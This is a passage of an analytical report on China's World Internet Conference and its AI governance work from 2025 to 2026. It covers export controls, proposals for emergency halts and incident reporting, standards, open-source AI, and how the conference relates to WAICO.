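The plan is weakest at this last stage. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a convention binds only those that join. The plan gives the United States and China no incentive to accept inspection of their leading AI companies. It also conflicts with the doctrine of cyber sovereignty, because a platform that reviewed compliance and could stop dangerous research would have power over Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. The report affirms both national sovereignty and international oversight without settling which would prevail in such a case. It also does not explain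 how the UN platform would relate to WAICO, the separate organization that China had proposed in July 2025 and launched a year later.

### Export controls

The political argument is clearest where Zeng and colleagues criticize export controls, "technological blockades" and "small cliques" that write rules for themselves. They argue that such controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them, and make governments less willing to deal with shared risks. They do not name the United States, but their footnotes cite American commentary on a January 2025 US rule that limited AI chip exports. The US government withdrew that rule in May, six months before the report came out, but kept other chip controls.

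The claim about cooperation matters most for safety. It is plausible because governments that distrust each other share less information. But the report includes a counterexample from November 2024, when the Chinese and US presidents agreed, while American chip controls were in force, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The report also omits China's own rare-earth export controls, which Beijing tightened in April 2025.

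The paper objects to restrictions decided by one country or a small group. It calls for international rules on computing power, data and open-source algorithms so that dangerous uses spread less easily, and it would let countries jointly restrict the spread of technology in an emergency.

### What the appendix recommends

The appendix contains 25 recommendations, each with an international precedent. Only two name an institution to carry them out.

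| What the entry provides | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| A named institution (2) | Development funds for AI through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks; public science communication led by the UN scientific panel |
| A procedure or shared tool, but no named body to run it (14) | Technology monitoring and early warning; regular review of safety standards; joint testing tools; a common risk classification; authentication of AI-generated content; rules for cross-border investigations; monitoring of frontier models; emergency halts to research or deployment; assessment of each country's participation and compliance; hearings on major decisions; reviews of whether governments and organizations keep their commitments; required risk assessments by companies and research institutes; arbitration; talks whose level rises with the risk |
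| Only an aim (9) | Agreement on preventing loss of control; coordinated management of chips, computing power and data; inclusive consultation; practical cooperation with developing countries; fair decision-making; technology transfer; long-term capacity building; duties that depend on a country's level of development; mutual recognition of standards |

Zeng and colleagues develop their financing proposals in the most detail. They suggest that lenders link debt relief to a country's progress in building AI capacity, and that computing centres in developing countries be paid for with both public and private money.

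Emergency halts would matter more for safety, but their design lacks its central parts: a way to decide that a model is dangerous, to obtain evidence that its developer might refuse to hand over, and to enforce a halt. The precedent in the appendix is the World Health Organization's Emergency Committee, which can only advise, and the recommendations that follow its advice do not bind governments. An AI body with the same powers could ask a company to stop training a model but could not force it to.

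### Sustainable development and the Hong Kong summit

The WIC released the committee's first report, *Governing AI for Good and for All—Empowering Global Sustainable Development*, on 14 April 2025 at its Asia-Pacific Summit in Hong Kong. A workshop on the report's recommendations followed the same day. According to China Daily, the report warns of an "intelligence divide" between countries that can develop and use AI and those that cannot. It recommends fairer access and affordable training programmes run jointly with low- and middle-income countries.

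Much of its evidence comes from more than 30 case studies, including China Mobile's AI model for rural medical emergencies and a Tencent Foundation project to protect wildlife. WIC members and experts contributed many of the case studies, so the collection is a good guide to what members are doing. Because organizations rarely submit their own failures, it is weak evidence of whether the projects work.

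### The standards report

Technical standards can determine which products a company can sell abroad, and laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on them to spell out what compliance means. In Wuzhen on 9 November 2025, the day after the main report's release, Higgins presented the committee's study of AI standards. SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025* (2025), from a European standards project in China, describes the study as joint work by CAICT and Higgins's association. The credits again list leaders and drafters separately, and name five people from CAICT and two from the WIC as the drafters.

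*全球人工智能标准发展报告* (呼, 杨 and colleagues, 2025; Chinese-language original) identifies four obstacles to developing AI standards. One is that standards develop more slowly than the technology. An international standard typically takes two to four years, while the length of tasks that leading AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months, according to the evaluation group METR. The industry is also hard to coordinate, because chipmakers, model developers and the businesses that use AI want different things from a standard. Governments disagree about regulation too, with the EU relying on law and the United States on voluntary industry rules.

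The fourth obstacle is the absence of developing countries. 呼 and colleagues attribute it to weak infrastructure, dependence on foreign chips and software, the emigration of skilled people, and too little representation in decision-making. They count 3,955 data centres in the United States, against 268 in India, 188 in Brazil and 223 in all of Africa. Data centres can differ enormously in size, but the gap is so wide that the general point still holds.

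The evidence about seats is less direct. 呼 and colleagues note that the Global Partnership on AI, a policy forum, had only two founding members from the global South, and repeat the figure of 118 countries missing from AI governance initiatives. Neither number measures attendance at the committees that write technical standards. Counting which countries send experts to those committees, and how many of their proposals are adopted, would have tested the claim directly.

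The report proposes that standards organizations subsidize travel, train experts from developing countries and publish in more languages. Its own contributors include the International Telecommunication Union, the British Standards Institution and dozens of Chinese companies and institutes, but no organization based in a developing country other than China.

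## 2026: frontier AI risk, open-source AI and a second Chinese-led body

In 2026 the WIC concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and open-source AI, which the WIC uses to mean models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, an intergovernmental body that works on many of the same issues and, unlike the WIC, has member states.

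### The frontier AI report

The AI Committee began its next large safety report at a symposium in Beijing on 20 March, where Zeng Yi presented an outline to more than 50 experts. According to the World Internet Conference (WIC), the report would examine where countries agree and disagree about AI risks, and whether existing rules can work together and adapt to new models. The experts came from WIPO, the OECD, UNESCO and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, and from companies including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. The WIC plans to publish a frontier AI report every year. These reports could show which risks are growing, but only if each edition measures the same things.

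A second seminar followed in Beijing on 15 July. Ren Xianliang spoke, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, sent a video address. The committee's 2025 report had proposed building a global AI platform around the UN office that Gill heads. One account of the seminar, 金融界's *前沿AI安全风险协同治理”研讨会在京召开提三点建议* (2026), is an AI-generated item on a financial news site, so its details may be unreliable. The risks it lists are misuse of models, cyberattacks, false information and the spread of dangers across borders. It mentions three recommendations but describes only one, which was to get better at identifying, assessing and monitoring risks as models improve.

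That list omits loss of human control, which Zeng had raised publicly eleven days earlier. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing, he said there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

The WIC released *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* at the Wuzhen Summit in November. Zeng told the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that it maps the risks, reviews current practice, identifies the main gaps in governance and proposes closer coordination. Only brief summaries are available, and they do not rank the risks, name the gaps or list the recommendations. They also do not answer two questions the 2025 report had left open: who would decide that a model is dangerous, and who could enforce a halt.

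A more detailed Chinese document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted it under the CAC's guidance. The framework distinguishes risks inside the models, risks in their use and wider effects on society, and has an appendix on managing AI agents. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through self-improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. The framework is a better guide than the WIC's reports to what the regulator expects of Chinese developers, though the WIC can add the views of foreign experts.

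### A duty to warn other countries

During the summit, Zeng proposed that countries notify each other of serious AI safety incidents. He told 光明网, the website of the state newspaper Guangming Daily, that countries should not each have to suffer the same failure and invent their own safeguards. At home, he wanted governments to treat safety as a public service by warning companies about hazards and helping to fix them.

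Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report accidents likely to spread radiation across borders. But radiation is hard to hide, and monitors in Sweden detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident. An AI developer can often keep a failure private, and a report may reveal a weakness that others could exploit. A working system would therefore need to define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting and specify who sees the information. Zeng did not discuss these details in the interview. His proposal is still more realistic than the emergency halts in the committee's 2025 report, because it gives no outside body power over a country's laboratories.

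Zeng also rejected the common view that safety must be balanced against development. He said research had shown that a model can be highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. If he is right, developers have less reason to skimp on safety. An open model might still not stay safe, however, because its users can change it after release.

### The summit of November 2026

The Wuzhen Summit ran from 2 to 5 November, and its main theme included open source for the first time. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) put attendance at about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions. The summit had 27 smaller forums, the most so far. The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, counted ten with AI or a related term in their titles and six that dealt directly with governance.

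Premier Li Qiang addressed the opening ceremony on 3 November. He said China would promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing, and would work towards an "open, inclusive and dynamic global ecosystem for digital innovation", according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Ministerial officials from nearly 20 countries held a separate meeting on people-centred AI.

The main policy document was the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. Like the Wuzhen Initiative of 2015, it is a non-binding appeal to governments, companies and the public.

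### Eighteen proposals for open AI

The initiative starts from the concentration of computing power, data and skilled people. Only a few countries and companies can build large general-purpose models, so AI could create a new digital divide. Its 18 proposals come under four headings:

- openness and development
- security and trustworthiness
- dialogue and governance
- mutual benefit and inclusiveness

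The Shanghai office of the internet regulator published the 18 points as a single long image, 网信上海's *一图读懂｜全球AI如何“开源开放* (2026). News reports give the headings and only a few of the proposals, mostly economic ones. 金融界's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026), which carries a state television report, mentions shared computing pools, shared high-quality datasets, a seed fund for open-source projects, and support for developing countries that want to build local systems on open models.

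This is needed because even a free model requires chips to run and data to adapt it, though adapting one costs far less than training one from scratch. Xinhua gave the example of Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, who used Alibaba's open model Qwen to build a system that gives farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customize.

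The computing pools would be the hardest part to deliver. A company can give the same model to a million users at little extra cost, but a chip that one country is using is not available to another. American export controls have also made advanced chips scarce in China. The proposals are not yet a programme, because the reports do not specify who would pay for the pools or the fund, how large they would be or who would decide on access.

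Open models also serve Chinese commercial interests. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, told the summit that Chinese companies had chosen open source because they wanted to look beyond their own gain. But Alibaba also sells the cloud computing that customers use to run its models. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute said the company was opening up its whole range of AI technology, including low-cost computing power. *综述丨国际论坛热议AI治理 强调应平衡创新与监管* (吴 and 程, 2026) repeats a July statement by China's industry ministry that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. The number of users is much smaller, because one user or automated system can download a model many times.

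The initiative also describes openness as public infrastructure and the starting point for governing AI. This favours China in its argument with the United States, whose leading companies keep their best models closed. If openness is the starting point, those companies have to justify their secrecy, whereas under a safety-first approach the developers of open models would have to justify each release.

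### What the engineers said about safety

Some of the clearest objections came from developers of open models. 光明网's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026) reported a discussion on the summit's main stage between Gao Xi, a DeepSeek research engineer, and Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models.

Liu named three added risks of open models. First, a developer cannot recall an open model after release, whereas the owner of a closed model can repair it at any time. Second, a company that runs its own model can filter requests and answers, but a downloaded model has only its built-in safeguards, which other developers may get around. Third, open release spreads AI faster, so dangerous abilities can spread faster too.

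Gao said closed models can also produce harmful text and images, but accepted that open release may make the problems worse. He said his colleagues were studying their models and limiting some abilities in the open versions. This is a significant admission from DeepSeek, whose reputation rests on openness. Limiting the open versions also follows from Liu's first point, since a company that cannot recall a model has to remove dangerous abilities before releasing it. Users with enough data and computing power may still be able to train some abilities back in.

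Neither engineer wanted to stop releasing models. Liu argued that restricting openness would not solve the problem on its own, and that laws and technical standards were also needed. Laws can punish misuse, but they are hard to enforce against someone who runs a model privately in another country. The argument for open release is therefore strongest for models that could do only limited harm if misused, and it weakens as models become more capable.

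Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, said that privacy, security and legitimate confidentiality could justify limits on openness if the limits were proportionate and transparent. To apply this test to AI, someone would have to decide before each release which abilities are too dangerous to share. DeepSeek's comments suggest that it makes at least some of those decisions itself.

### WAICO and the Shanghai conference

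Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai that is separate from the WIC. Chinese diplomats then presented the plan to other governments and named Shanghai as the likely seat. WAICO began a year after the proposal with 29 founding member states.

| | WIC | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies, institutes, associations and individuals | Governments |
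| Legal basis | Membership organization without a treaty | Agreement between states |
| Main sponsor in the Chinese government | CAC | Foreign Ministry, which promoted the plan abroad in 2025 |
| Seat | Beijing | Shanghai |
| Task | Meetings, research and voluntary guidance on the internet and AI | Cooperation between governments on AI development, skills and governance |

The two could divide the work, with companies and researchers discussing ideas in the WIC and governments acting on them through WAICO. Consistent with this, Nahima Díaz, who heads Nicaragua's telecommunications regulator, praised WAICO at the Wuzhen summit as a platform for exchanging knowledge and training specialists. Hu Naying of CAICT suggested another division, in which the International Telecommunication Union would produce technical standards and the Wuzhen Summit would bring different groups together to reach agreement.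 Her remarks, as 龚 and colleagues reported them, gave WAICO no role.

In practice the subjects overlap, and a foreign expert on frontier AI could have attended three Chinese meetings on much the same questions within a week. Four days after the AI Committee's July seminar, a forum at the WAIC released five pieces of work on frontier AI and agents, including technical tools, risk grading and emergency plans, according to 第一财经's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in AI safety exchanges, also ran a workshop at the conference. It covered how to assess frontier risks and how countries could recognize each other's safety standards, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2026).

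The WIC may be losing standing, though none of this amounts to open rivalry. In a September report for Xinhua, 吴 and 程 listed Xi's 2023 initiative, the WAIC and WAICO among China's contributions to AI governance, but not the WIC. One news report is weak evidence of official priorities, but the choice of speakers that year supports the same conclusion.

WAICO is also in tension with the 2025 report of the WIC's committee, which opposed "small cliques" and called for the United Nations to be at the centre. WAICO started with about 15% of UN member states as members. Its supporters can reply that it concentrates on practical help and does not replace the UN, but it will need many more members before it can speak for the developing world.

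### Who speaks at Wuzhen

The seniority of the Chinese speakers is a rough measure of how much the leadership values the summit. The table leaves out Xi's written and video messages and the scaled-down 2020 meeting.

| Year | Most senior Chinese speaker | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ma Kai | Vice-premier |
| 2015 | Xi Jinping | President and Party leader |
| 2016 | Liu Yunshan | Member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body |
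| 2017 | Wang Huning | Member of the Standing Committee |
| 2018 and 2019 | Huang Kunming | Head of the propaganda department |
| 2021 | Liu He, by video | Vice-premier |
| 2022 and 2023 | Li Shulei | Head of the propaganda department |
| 2024 | Ding Xuexiang | Vice-premier and member of the Standing Committee |
| 2025 | Li Shulei | Head of the propaganda department |
| 2026 | Li Qiang | Premier |

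Li Qiang was the most senior speaker at Wuzhen since Xi in 2015, so the conference clearly still matters to the leadership. But on AI, the WAIC in Shanghai now gets the more senior speaker and the earlier announcement. Li had already spoken there in 2024 and 2025, and Xi gave the keynote in July 2026. The first of the four points in Xi's speech, printed in 人民日报 (2026), encouraged open source, a theme the Wuzhen conference took up in November.

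### Ministers, the United Nations and the West

Attendance at Wuzhen has changed little in a decade, and the 2026 total falls between those of 2015 and 2016. Guests came from 138 countries and regions, but fewer than 20 governments took part in the ministerial meeting. Four foreign prime ministers attended in 2015, while Xinhua's report on the 2026 opening quoted one senior foreign politician, Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister. She praised the summit as an example of common governance and called for inclusive, open-source AI. Spain has sought closer ties with China than many EU governments have, so her visit is not a sign of wider European support.

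Most of the other governments named in the coverage are those of developing countries. Zambia and Tonga had also sent officials to the WIC's Asia-Pacific Summit in Hong Kong in April. At the law forum in Wuzhen, a Lao deputy minister warned that AI could widen the gap between countries. I Nyoman Adhiarna, from the training agency of Indonesia's communications ministry, said his country was at an early stage in governing AI and wanted to learn from China and others, according to 光明网's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026).

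This interest gives the WIC an opening to train officials. In November it announced an e-commerce guide for developing economies and a plan to support projects under its "shared future" slogan. The plan will support research, meetings and publishing, according to the Chongqing news site 华龙网. Meetings and publishing spread ideas and contacts rather than technical skills, so a ministry that needs people who can test an AI system would gain more from courses or access to computing power.

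United Nations officials take part regularly. Seizo Onoe, who directs standards work at the International Telecommunication Union, opened a WIC workshop on open source and AI rules in Switzerland in July with Francis Gurry, according to China Daily (2026). At the opening in Wuzhen, Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs and a former Chinese diplomat, called for a strong multistakeholder system of internet governance. The summit's founders had set out to challenge that model. Chinese officials now accept the term "multistakeholder" more easily than they did in 2014, though accepting it commits them to little at a meeting where no one votes.

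American participation came from companies and researchers. IBM and AMD were among 15 companies that received WIC awards, but neither can negotiate for the US government. Relations between the US and Chinese governments had become more difficult that summer. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on China's technology policy, covered retaliatory cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models and described the Shanghai conference as Beijing's chance to present a different approach to global AI development. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discussed that conference alongside the G7 meeting in France, where AI executives joined national leaders, and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, to which all 193 member states were invited. Neither account treats Wuzhen as central to the US-China contest.

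Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in an article on the World Internet Conference website that legislation in the EU, the United States and China was very similar on testing systems, deploying them safely and monitoring their performance. This overstates how much the United States has legislated, since it has no general federal law on AI. But similar testing methods would give engineers from all three something practical to discuss in Wuzhen, even while their governments disagree about chips and open models.
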